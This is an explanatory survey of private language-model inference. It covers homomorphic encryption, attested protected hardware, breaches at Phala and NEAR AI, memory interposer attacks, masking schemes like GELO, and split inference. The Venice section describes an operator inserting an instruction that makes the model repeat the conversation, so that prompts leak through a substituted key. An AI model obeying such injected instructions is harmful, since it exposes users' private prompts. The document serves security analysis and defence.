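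A server using homomorphic encryption can only add and multiply, so it replaces nonlinear functions with polynomials. In *Crypto-Nets*, Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) proved that polynomials can approximate any neural network with continuous activation functions as closely as desired, provided that the inputs stay within a fixed range. Between −1 and 1, for example, x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but at −11 it gives about 55 instead of 0. Designers therefore need to know in advance how large the numbers in their network can get.

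Higher-degree polynomials are more accurate but need more multiplications. Degrees also multiply from layer to layer, so 32 layers of quadratics amount to a polynomial of degree 2³², over four billion. Xie and colleagues therefore suggested imitating deep networks with shallow, wide ones. Chou and colleagues called the activation function (the nonlinear step) the most computationally demanding operation in the network. They restricted its polynomial and the weights to powers of two, which take much less computation to multiply by, and removed many of the weights. These changes made encrypted recognition of handwritten digits about 30 times faster than CryptoNets, one of the first working systems, and cut the time from minutes to seconds.

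Language models use more difficult functions. Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, which takes exponentials and a division. GELU is a smooth version of the function that replaces negatives with zero, and normalisation divides by a square root. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They explain that weighted sums take most of the computing time on ordinary data, but nonlinear functions take most of it under encryption. Which nonlinear function is most demanding depends on the encryption method. GELU causes the most traffic in multiparty computation but is a fairly simple polynomial under homomorphic encryption, where the square root in normalisation needs the longest chain of multiplications.

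Designers therefore often speed up a system by changing the model, which may change its answers somewhat. Only seven of the 62 systems run the model exactly, while 40 use approximations and 14 alter its structure.

### What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

A proof for a multiparty protocol typically shows that someone could produce everything a party sees without knowing the other parties' inputs. In the example, one server sees a 12, and anyone could produce a number like that by picking at random from 0 to 15, so what the server sees can't contain information about the secret.

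Homomorphic encryption needs an extra assumption, usually that a certain lattice problem is hard. One such problem is to find a secret list of numbers from many equations that each contain a small error. If the equations were exact, eliminating one unknown at a time would solve them. But each elimination step magnifies the errors, and nobody knows a practical method once there are hundreds of unknowns. The proofs show that an attacker who could tell two encrypted prompts apart could also solve the lattice problem. A fast way to solve that problem would make the proofs useless.

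This possibility became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Some of those standards also rely on lattice problems, so the disclosure gives no reason to doubt lattice-based homomorphic encryption. But it isn't an assessment of those schemes, which have their own designs and settings. The companies also called the weaknesses unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so what those papers mean for homomorphic encryption is a separate question.

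Secret sharing between servers depends on the servers not colluding, because anyone with both shares can add them to recover the data. Mann and colleagues suggest that two competing cloud providers could run the servers. Competitors have less reason to cooperate, but a court could order both to hand over their shares. Keeping one share on the user's own device removes the need to assume that the servers won't collude, but the device then has to take part throughout the calculation, which is hard for a phone.

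Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 also assume an honest-but-curious adversary, and only four protect against one that cheats. Protection against cheating adds substantial overhead. In one system that Mann and colleagues describe, protected hardware signs every message, which made inference take about three times as long. Some other designs have protected hardware check one-time masks, which moves part of the trust to the chip maker.

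The proofs usually cover confidentiality but not whether the answer is right. A server computing on ciphertext could run a smaller model and return its answer in valid encrypted form, and the user would have no proof that anything was wrong. The server still sees when a request arrives, where it comes from and how large it is.

### Speed records and what they leave out

According to Das and colleagues, the largest model in a conventional encrypted system grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. It was still 13 billion in July 2026, when they finished collecting papers, although the largest ordinary models had passed a trillion. The table shows their figures for four systems running models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

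| System | Set-up | Time per token | Traffic per token | Counted in the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers on a 20 Gbit/s local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Whole calculation |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties and a helper, with graphics processors | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | Excludes 255–419 GB of keys per query |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties, with ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Whole calculation |
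| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic encryption on four graphics processors | 52 s | Not given | Average over 32 prompts at once |

SIGMA's time of 38 seconds, the shortest of the four in the table, leaves out the delivery of keys that a helper has to prepare for each query. Sending these 419 GB of keys over a 9.4 Gbit/s connection would take about six minutes, more than nine times as long. A single user would wait about 28 minutes per token with NEXUS and about 14 minutes with BumbleBee, although NEXUS looks 16 times faster in the table and, unlike BumbleBee, ran on graphics processors.

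PUMA took about a fifth as long as BumbleBee, but it needs a fast local network and three servers that don't collude. BumbleBee needs only the user and the provider, but it transfers so much data that sending the data for one token over a 100 Mbit/s home connection would take about seven and a half minutes, not counting computing time.

### Which speed comparisons are fair

Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of the 62 systems for such mismatches, and only one pair passed. To pass, two systems had to match on what they hide, whom they protect against, what kind of model they run and how exactly they run it. They also had to measure the same kinds of resource use, process prompts in similar batches, use a similar network and report enough detail for a reader to check.

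That figure makes the field look worse than it is, because 1,496 of the pairs run different kinds of workload, such as classifying a sentence and writing a reply, and few people would compare those anyway. But of the other 395 pairs, 339 conflicted on at least one point and 55 lacked information needed for the comparison. The most common conflicts concerned the parties' trustworthiness and exactly how the system ran the model. The researchers recorded the details by hand and had a language model read the papers independently as a check. They corrected 4% of the entries, too few to change the overall picture.

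The pair that passed was NEXUS and Euston, because one team had rebuilt the other's system to compare the two directly. The teams still disagree about whether to count computation on the user's device. Researchers often compare BOLT and BumbleBee, which matched on six of the eight points, but the papers didn't report enough to determine whether they matched on the other two.

A speed comparison is therefore fair when both systems run on the same machines and network, with the same model and the same assumptions about who might cheat. The eight conditions don't include the type of processor, so two published results could meet all of them and still differ mainly because one team had better hardware. Comparisons between model sizes within one paper are usually fair too, since the rest of the set-up stays the same.

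Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but all 49 also made other changes, such as using smaller models, rougher approximations, bigger batches or faster hardware. A reported tenfold speed-up may therefore be only partly due to a better protocol.

### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026 the Belgian-American company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of a chatbot that uses homomorphic encryption throughout. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the chatbot runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, starts answering within five seconds and then writes about two tokens a second. Belfort's more detailed page, *Current limitations*, gives the speed as 1.7 tokens a second.

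This is a big step from minutes per token, though it isn't clear how much of it comes from better methods rather than hardware. De Poorter's announcement says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes but doesn't name them or their hardware, so by the standards of the 62-system review, readers can't tell whether the comparison is fair. De Poorter also calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data, but NEXUS had already run one without help from the user's device during the calculation, and *EncryptedLLM* had benchmarked the older and much smaller GPT-2 on encrypted data. Bel-0's clearer advances are its speed and the fact that anyone can try it.

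Bel-0 uses very little bandwidth. The encrypted prompt is about 0.5 MB, and a whole exchange with a 100-token answer is about 1.4 MB. At BumbleBee's rate, the same answer would require transferring 560 GB. The device encrypts the prompt, waits and decrypts the answer, so an ordinary phone connection is enough for each request.

The preview has strict limits:

- A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together at most 513.
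- Bel-0 keeps no conversation history, so each question starts from nothing.
- The eight processors serve one user at a time.

De Poorter recommends Bel-0 for summarising or classifying documents, but most documents are too long for it. Belfort explains that longer texts need more encrypted data in the processors' memory and more precise calculations.

Belfort announced that only the user holds the key, but in the preview all users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt, including the operator, can therefore decrypt it. Belfort discloses this and tells people to use only test data. It chose a shared key because the server needs about 45 GB of additional keys per secret key to compute on the ciphertext and refresh it. With individual keys, every user would have to upload those 45 GB once, which takes about two hours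 at 50 Mbit/s. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, so homomorphic encryption itself does not require a shared key.

Inference on larger models is still slow. Das and colleagues estimated that with 70 billion parameters, the older systems would take from about two minutes per token for SIGMA, excluding its 1.4 TB of keys, to about four hours for a single prompt on NEXUS. An ordinary system takes tens of milliseconds per token. Bel-0, released after this study, seems to improve the outlook for speed. If its time per token grew at the rates that Das and colleagues assumed, a 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly three to eight seconds per token on similar hardware. This assumes that the hardware has enough memory and that the larger model needs no extra precision, neither of which anyone has shown. Belfort plans models of 27 and 70 billion parameters, which would allow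 direct measurements.

Cost may matter more than speed for most users. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one processor could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, so a 500-token reply would cost about 18 cents. That price might be acceptable for a contract or a medical file, but it is high for everyday questions to a fairly small model.

### Lookups on encrypted data

Simple lookups are much easier than neural networks because they need only weighted sums. Suppose a server has a table with the entries 7, 4 and 9, and a phone needs to fetch the second entry without revealing which one it is fetching. It sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each by the matching entry and adds the results, which gives an encryption of 0 × 7 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 9 = 4. The server has to go through the whole table, but the encryption hides which entry it returned.

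Apple has used homomorphic encryption for lookups on iPhones since iOS 18 in 2024. Live Caller ID Lookup lets a phone ask a server about an incoming number, such as whether it belongs to a known spammer, without revealing the number. Enhanced Visual Search helps the Photos app recognise landmarks. The phone runs a small neural network on part of a picture, encrypts the resulting list of numbers and sends it to a server, which compares it with a collection of landmarks by computing weighted sums. The phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match, so the server never has to perform a nonlinear step on encrypted data.

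## Audits of protected hardware and attacks on it

When an iPhone needs a full neural network in the cloud, it encrypts the request and sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where protected hardware decrypts the request and runs an ordinary model on it. Apple doesn't use homomorphic encryption for this. The processor works on unencrypted data, which takes far less computation than working on ciphertext.

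### How a request reaches a protected machine

The protection usually has two parts. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor modes that shield a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on part of a real one) from the real computer's owner. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors have a similar mode for the model's arithmetic. A request then goes through five steps:

1. The device asks the machine for evidence and sends along a fresh random number.
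2. The machine returns an attestation that the chip has signed. It contains the random number, the version of the chip's built-in software, a public key that belongs to the machine, and a fingerprint of the code that started. The fingerprint is a short value that changes completely if anyone alters one character of the code.
3. The device checks the chip maker's signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If anything doesn't match, it sends nothing.
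4. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it. A program inside the machine decrypts it and passes it to the model.
5. The program encrypts the reply before it leaves the machine.

The journal app solstone uses these checks in its cloud service for people whose computers are too old to run its model. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and Nvidia's evidence for the graphics processor before it sends anything. The expected values are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.

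The user has to trust the code as well as the chip makers. An attestation shows which program is running, but it is just as valid if that program logs every prompt. Somebody has to read the code and confirm that the published version produces the published fingerprint. Settings matter too, because a blank password can make a secure program insecure.

The solstone developers list many gaps in their own service. The model server keeps saved state from recent prompts until newer data replaces it or the machine restarts, and a second cache, used for pictures, doesn't separate one user's data from another's. The service doesn't pad its streamed replies, so an eavesdropper can still learn from their size and timing. An older version with two known security flaws still answers some requests while users update their apps. No outsider has audited the design or rebuilt the software to check the fingerprint.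 Other services may well have similar gaps that they haven't published.

### Replayed and diverted attestations

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp on protected hardware. Trail of Bits, the security company that audited it, reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the attestation originally contained no timestamp and no random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to impersonate it indefinitely. The random number prevents this, because an old attestation can't contain a number the device has just chosen.

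The auditors also looked at how the app checks the version of the processor's built-in software. Compromised software could report a false version. Meta now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD, which the software can't forge, and the app rejects any version older than a set minimum.

A more basic problem is that an attestation describes a machine's software but not its location or owner. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption of web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects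 Meta's system and Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems.

The attacker still needs a compromised machine to receive the diverted connection, so the attack doesn't give access to every protected server. But a break-in at one machine can endanger users who believe they are connected to another. In solstone's design, the machine signs a second statement based on a value from the live connection, which should make diversion harder. However, solstone's evidence doesn't yet show that a machine belongs to the company.

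### What outsiders can check at each service

Apple gives outsiders unusually good access to its Private Cloud Compute servers. It publishes their software, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software is in a public log. Researchers can run that software on their own computers and earn rewards for finding flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such flaw, a path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The case shows that outside review of the service works, and that software Apple had designed for the service still contained a serious bug. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so no separate chip maker vouches for the hardware.

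In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips inside a protected environment. The security company NCC Group, hired by Google to review the system, found, among other things, a timing leak in the part that hides users' network addresses. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

In 2025, Anthropic published a design for using trusted virtual machines to run the programs that handle readable prompts. Experts can examine the design for errors, but the document does not give customers an attestation to check.

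Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added protected hardware to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a separate copy of the model, on Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia graphics processors. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that every answer comes with an attestation, which can be compared with a record of the approved configuration held by Intel. Cohere planned to publish all the software that serves the model but had not yet done so at launch, so customers could confirm that the approved software was running but couldn't fully examine what it did. Kerner also found it unclear whether the check happens for each request or only when the machine starts, in which case it would miss anything that went wrong later.

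OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Prompts and responses stay encrypted outside the protected hardware, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). A companion system, Private Safety Processing, scans for misuse without storing customer data. Its reports are worth auditing because a warning that leaves the protected machine reveals something about the prompt, even if only a category of misuse. The test doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT, and OpenAI has given no date for a general release.

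Protected hardware slows inference much less than homomorphic encryption does. Researchers at Phala found in 2024 that protection on Nvidia's H100 processor slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The slowdown was almost zero for large models and long texts, because most of the extra time goes into moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics processor. Cohere charges nothing extra for its protected version. Supply may be a bigger obstacle than speed, since OpenAI is still adding protected machines before it can offer the service widely.

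### Phala's server in bypass mode

Phala sells privacy as its main feature, yet it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos test. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) uses Phala's incident report to explain that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without the full protection. The attackers also needed a way in, which they found in Phala's monitoring dashboard, outside the protected hardware.

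Miller argues that the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. That seems plausible, but a customer pays for the whole service, including the staff who choose the settings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported a similar problem, in which real customer traffic passed through Phala software left in bypass mode.

In principle, a device that checked the attestation strictly should have refused such a server. Many of Phala's customers probably never made that check, because most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and developers who use a reseller usually leave such details to the reseller. OpenRouter sent Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November, when the traffic stopped.

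Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier problem with the company's management systems. On 1 June, an attacker used a bug in its programming interface to change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes. Protected hardware is little help if someone can replace or reconfigure the machine through the service that manages it, unless the customer notices that the attestation has changed.

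Protected-hardware providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the companies OpenRouter removed. But one case isn't enough to conclude that they are worse than other providers.

### NEAR AI's exploited model server

In November 2026, an attacker got inside the protected hardware at NEAR AI, another provider of private inference, while the protection was switched on. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that serves its models, to run their own code on one inference server. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

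The hardware worked as its makers promise. It keeps out the machine's owner and other programs, but the attacker was running code inside the protected area, where prompts are readable. Attestation did not detect the attack because the fingerprint records the code that the machine started with. That code was the software NEAR AI had approved, which contained the vulnerability.

NEAR AI's report attributes the break-in to an SGLang vulnerability, but Miller's account puts more of the responsibility on the company. SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, which can execute code contained in the data it receives. Its developers expect operators to protect that route with an administrator's password, and NEAR AI never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy (the program that receives requests first), let the attacker reach the route from outside.

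The attacker moved from the inference server to other systems and downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details for about 100 users of a retired chat product. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran on older machines without protected hardware. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from the chat product. It replaced its credentials, fixed the flaw on all its servers and told the affected users.

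The report says that the attacker could have observed confidential requests, but not whether they did. Reading a program's memory may leave no trace, so NEAR AI may never know. Its customers still had one advantage over those of an ordinary provider: the company publishes its code and settings, so outsiders could trace within weeks how the attack worked.

### What volunteer audits caught and missed

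Those public files had also let outsiders look for security flaws before the attack. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and the outside world. They missed that one of the routes could run code and that the proxy had a bug. Each of these facts looked like a minor weakness on its own.

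Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a flaw at Venice, a reseller that offers end-to-end encryption to models on NEAR AI's and Phala's machines. The user's device encrypts the prompt to the protected machine. But the key that the machine uses to encrypt its answer travels in a separate header, outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request. A Venice employee, or someone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answer.

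A security researcher who uses the name KTibow found the problem in November. KTibow also pointed out that Venice or Phala could add an instruction asking the model to repeat the whole conversation so far. If the answer were encrypted to the wrong key, this would expose the prompt too, without breaking the encryption.

These reviewers worked voluntarily from the providers' public code and attestations. Miller counts only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice share, a 2025 review by zkSecurity of a component called dstack. He knows of no private inference provider in this group with a bug bounty that covers its service. In a paid review outside this group, Cure53 (2026) tested the AI service of the VPN company ExpressVPN, which also relies on protected hardware. It noted a lack of forward secrecy, so someone who records encrypted traffic and later obtains a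 long-term key could decrypt it.

*Is private inference real yet?* is a volunteer project that rates how far outsiders can verify each provider. It puts Tinfoil at stage 1 because its reviewers confirmed that the settings Tinfoil can still change don't affect the path that prompts take. RedPill's models on a network called Chutes remain at stage 0. Their attestation leaves out the configuration's fingerprint and the evidence for the graphics processor, so nobody can match what is running to the published code. A provider with a high rating could still have a bug like NEAR AI's, because the ratings measure how much a user can check.

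### Attacks with access to the server

Other attacks target the chips themselves. Encrypted data travels over wires between the processor and the memory chips, and an attacker can record that traffic by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket.

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack of this kind on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, using equipment they built for under $1,000. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. Someone who sees the same encrypted data at an address twice therefore knows that the original value was the same, but not what it was. By watching for such repetitions while the processor signed something, the researchers could work out the secret signing key.

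An attack on one server can expose prompts sent to other machines. After WireTap, a related 2025 attack on an older Intel technology called SGX, Phala said that stolen attestation keys let an attacker forge attestations. An attacker could extract a key from a server they own, then use it to make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. Users who accept any machine with a valid attestation could then send their prompts to that computer.

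Phala (2025) responded to TEE.fail by saying that its cloud customers were safe because the attack requires direct physical access to a running server. It also said that attestation alone can't prove where the protected code runs. This weakens its assurance, because customers who can't check the server's location have to take the provider's word that nobody could reach it.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that the attack is cheap and fast for someone with physical access to the server. In a large data centre, though, the attacker would have to get the equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data, and several people would know about it. It is therefore reasonable for most users to rely on the data centre's physical security. That is a weaker promise than the usual sales claim that the machine's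 owner can't read the data, because the owner also controls the building.

A newer attack, DDRop, tampers with memory as well as reading it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that an attacker who controls the server and has a DDR5 interposer can feed the processor old encrypted data in place of new. For example, a program might store a 1 to allow debugging during startup and later overwrite it with a 0. If the attacker puts the old ciphertext back, the processor decrypts it to a 1 and does not detect that it is out of date. The attack affects both Intel's and AMD's protected modes, so switching from one to the other wouldn't avoid it.

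Intel and AMD don't intend their products to prevent physical attacks like these. Users who worry about criminals, curious employees or software flaws can reasonably accept this limit. Those who worry about the operator itself, or a government that could order it to cooperate, have a stronger reason to choose homomorphic encryption, whose protection doesn't depend on who has physical access to the machine.

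### Sending masked work to an ordinary graphics chip

Before graphics processors had a protected mode, running a neural network in the protected part of a server was slow. Slalom, a 2018 design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, keeps control in the protected processor but sends the weighted sums to an ordinary graphics chip nearby. The protected program hides each input with a random number, or mask, before sending it.

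With an input of 5, a mask of 7 and a weight of 3, the chip receives 12 and returns 36. The protected program subtracts 3 × 7 = 21 to get 15, which is 3 × 5. It then applies the nonlinear function to this unmasked result, which avoids the problem that made the additive mask fail in the first section. As with secret sharing, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so the 5 cannot be inferred from the 12.

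But the program needs the value of 3 × 7 in advance, and computing it takes as much work as the original calculation. Slalom therefore prepares the masks and their products ahead of time, when the machine is less busy. The answer then comes faster, but the total work is not reduced.

Slalom can also catch a chip that returns wrong answers. Suppose the chip must apply the weights (2, 3) and (1, 4) to the input (5, 7), which should give 31 and 33. The protected program secretly combines the two sets of weights in advance, for example the first plus twice the second, which gives (4, 11). It computes 4 × 5 + 11 × 7 = 97 and compares this with 31 + 2 × 33, also 97. If the chip had returned 30 instead of 31, the totals would differ. A single extra sum can check a whole layer, and because the combination is kept secret from the chip, wrong answers can't be tailored to pass. With both privacy and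 checking, Slalom processed images 4 to 11 times as fast as running the whole network in the protected processor.

Origami, a 2019 design, masks only the early layers, then passes the hidden states to the graphics chip unmasked, on the assumption that an attacker can no longer rebuild the input image from them. It sets the switching point by testing with an image generator as the attacker. The later DRAG and FIA-Flow attacks make the assumption risky.

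### Why masks must stay fresh

Reusing a mask reveals the difference between two inputs, as with the one-time numbers in multiparty computation. If the protected program adds the mask 7 to both 5 and 9, the chip receives 12 and 16, which are also 4 apart.

For text, the difference between two embeddings can identify both words. In the toy embedding table, "cold" is (1, 3), "flu" is (2, 1) and "rent" is (5, 0). "Cold" minus "flu" is (−1, 2), and no other pair has that difference. An operator who sees two masked words and knows that they share a mask can subtract one from the other and look up the result.

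It is also unsafe to save work by preparing a few masks and combining them in new ways for each message. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). The program hides "cold" once with (10, 20) and once with (4, 8), so the chip receives (11, 23) and (5, 11). If the operator knows or guesses that both messages contain the same word, they can subtract one from the other to get (6, 12), which reveals that the second number of every mask is twice the first.

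The operator can then cancel any later mask by subtracting twice the first number from the second. If the chip sees (8, 13), the result is 13 − 16 = −3. Of the three words, only "flu" gives the same value (1 − 4 = −3), so it was the hidden word. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a handful of prepared masks would leave nearly all combinations of those numbers exposed. Preparing more masks makes the attack harder but brings back the work that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

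### GELO and its attack tests

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, a March 2026 design by Anatoly Belikov and Ilya Fedotov, avoids this preparation. It is for operators that have a few graphics processors with a protected mode and many more without. The protected processor runs most of the model and sends out the largest multiplications in the attention layers. Before sending a batch of hidden states, it blends the tokens with one another in secret proportions:

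U = AH

H holds the hidden states, one row per token, and A is a random matrix that the protected processor uses once. The ordinary chip multiplies U by the public weights W. The protected processor then undoes the blending:

A⁻¹(AHW) = HW

For the earlier embeddings of "cold" and "flu", the protected processor might send the chip their sum, (3, 4), and "cold" plus twice "flu", (5, 5). With the weights (2, 3), the chip returns 18 and 25. The protected processor then computes 2 × 18 − 25 = 11 for "cold" and 25 − 18 = 7 for "flu", the same values as without blending. It needs only the blending coefficients to do this, so it has no products to prepare.

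Blending by rotation is faster than more general blending and loses less accuracy to rounding, but it leaves the sum of squares in each column unchanged. For a batch containing "cold" and "flu", the sum for the first column is 1² + 2² = 5. For "cold" and "rent", it would be 1² + 5² = 26. An operator could use these totals to test a guess about the text. GELO therefore adds random rows, about 5% of the batch and 4 to 10 times as long as the average real row, so that the operator can compute only the combined totals from the data on the chip. More general blending also hides the original totals, but it is slower to undo.

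The designers tried several attacks that used access to the ordinary chip's memory. One used statistical methods for separating mixed signals, like those that separate two voices on two recordings. Another gave the attacker some known rows to start from. They also trained a network with 60 million parameters to undo the blending. All failed against strong blending with the extra rows. The tests favoured the attacker in one way, since the network received complete batches that a real attacker would first have to piece together.

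Still, the designers ran every attack themselves, and their network is small by current standards. ObfusLM also looked safe against several attacks before DeepInvert succeeded against it. Unlike ObfusLM, GELO changes its secret with every batch, so an operator can't collect many messages under one secret. It also keeps the first few layers, where the hidden states are closest to the words, in the protected processor. KV-Shield, an earlier hybrid, reused one secret shuffle on public weights, so it has the same weakness as STIP. KV-Cloak also reused secrets, which gave it a related weakness.

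GELO also assumes that the ordinary chip follows instructions, so it lacks Slalom's check for wrong answers. In a test of the calculations alone, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, GELO added 20% to 30% to the computing time. At full 32-bit precision, the model's top-ranked next token never changed. In bfloat16, a shorter number format common on AI servers, it changed about 1.2% of the time because of rounding. A prototype that sent the work to a separate machine spent most of its time moving data, so the 20% to 30% figure doesn't yet apply to a working service.

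## Benchmarks of dividing work between a device and the cloud

A phone, camera or sensor can run part of a neural network and leave the rest to the cloud, or use a small local model to decide what to send. How much of the work it can do depends on its memory, processor, battery and upload speed.

### What a device can afford

*Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) compared running AlexNet, an image classifier, in the cloud and on a board with a tablet's processor. Uploading a 152 kB photograph took 870 milliseconds over 3G, 180 over LTE and 95 over Wi-Fi, and a server's graphics processor then classified it in 6 milliseconds. The board's own graphics processor classified the photograph in 81 milliseconds, faster than the cloud on any of the three connections. It also used less energy than uploading over 3G or LTE, but more than uploading over Wi-Fi.

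With language models, the pattern is reversed. A text prompt contains very little data, but generating each token of the reply takes billions of operations. *Splitwise* (2025), a study of dividing language models between devices and the cloud, found that sending everything to the cloud used little of the device's energy, while running models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the device used a great deal.

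Small sensors can handle less computation than phones. In *Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in IoT*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2019) rated the computation for adding random noise as light, for running a neural network as moderate and for homomorphic encryption as generally infeasible on such devices. The rating for homomorphic encryption is out of date for phones, since iPhones now encrypt lookups this way, but it's still plausible for a battery-powered sensor. Obfuscators of a few megabytes, like the ones for small connected devices, need a moderate amount of computation on this scale.

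### Finding the fastest cut

In split inference, a designer can cut the network after any layer. For a cut after layer j:

total time = device time for layers 1 to j + (size of layer j's output ÷ upload speed) + cloud time for the remaining layers

Neurosurgeon, a system by Kang and colleagues, predicts each layer's running time from its type and size, checks the connection speed and the server's load, and splits the network between device and cloud at the point with the lowest total time. To save battery, it instead chooses the split that minimizes the energy the device spends on computing and uploading.

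Suppose a network has three layers that take 10, 20 and 60 milliseconds on a phone and 1, 2 and 6 milliseconds in the cloud. The input photograph is 150 kB, the first layer's output is 300 kB, the second's is 30 kB, and the third's is a label of negligible size.

| Cut | Total time at 1 kB per millisecond | Total time at 10 kB per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Send the photograph | 159 ms | **24 ms** |
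| After layer 1 | 318 ms | 48 ms |
| After layer 2 | **66 ms** | 39 ms |
| Run everything on the phone | 90 ms | 90 ms |

Splitting the neural network after layer 2 is fastest on the slow connection, because that layer shrinks the data. On the fast connection, sending the raw photograph is fastest.

Neurosurgeon's choices show the same pattern. Kang and colleagues tested eight networks for images, speech and text on three kinds of connection, with and without the device's graphics processor. Neurosurgeon found the fastest cut in 44 of the 48 cases, and on average it was 3.1 times as fast as sending everything to the cloud. But it sent the raw input in 18 cases, ran the whole network on the device in 29, and cut a network in the middle only once. Better connections led to less privacy, since it sent raw data in four of the 16 cases on 3G and eight of the 16 on Wi-Fi.

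The one cut in the middle wasn't ideal for privacy either. It came just before AlexNet's first fully connected layer and halved the cloud-only time over Wi-Fi. He and colleagues recommended running that layer on the device too, but this would add a lot of time, because the layer accounts for 45% of AlexNet's running time on the board. A designer who cares about privacy would have to rule out the shallow cuts first and then choose the fastest of the rest.

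### Uploading hidden states

English text takes up about four bytes per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kB. If a model's hidden states have 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, split inference has to upload:

1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8.2 MB

For a 1,000-token prompt, a language model that stores 4,096 two-byte numbers per token produces 8.2 MB of hidden states at each layer, about 2,000 times the size of the text. At 10 megabits per second, the text takes about 3 milliseconds to upload and the hidden states take 6.6 seconds. Splitting the model at a different layer doesn't reduce the upload, because every layer of a typical language model produces hidden states of the same size. Image networks have pooling layers, which shrink the data, but language models usually have nothing similar. Storing each number in one byte would halve the upload. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version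 uses 8,192 numbers per token, so the same prompt takes 16.4 MB.

Once the prompt is uploaded, each new token takes only about 8 kB in each direction, and the main delay is waiting for the reply. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, ran the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on a desktop graphics card and the other 28 in a data centre. Each token took 120 milliseconds, with 77 spent on the network, 26 on the desktop and 16 in the data centre. That is about 8 tokens a second, compared with about 39 when the same card ran the whole model. Guessing several tokens per round trip raised the split speed to about 9, or to between 13 and 17 on a better connection. Splitting a model that already fits on the user's machine therefore makes it slower, but the case for splitting is stronger with models that don't fit.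 Cunningham estimates six or seven tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model but didn't test one.

Cunningham also trained a small network to recover tokens from the uploaded hidden states. It recovered 59% of tokens when the desktop ran the first two layers, 44% with four, 45% with six and 35% with eight. The number of layers the desktop runs after the cloud's part also matters, because the hidden states that come back reveal the reply. Each extra layer adds about 3 milliseconds per token, so running eight layers at each end instead of two would raise the time per token from 120 to about 150 milliseconds.

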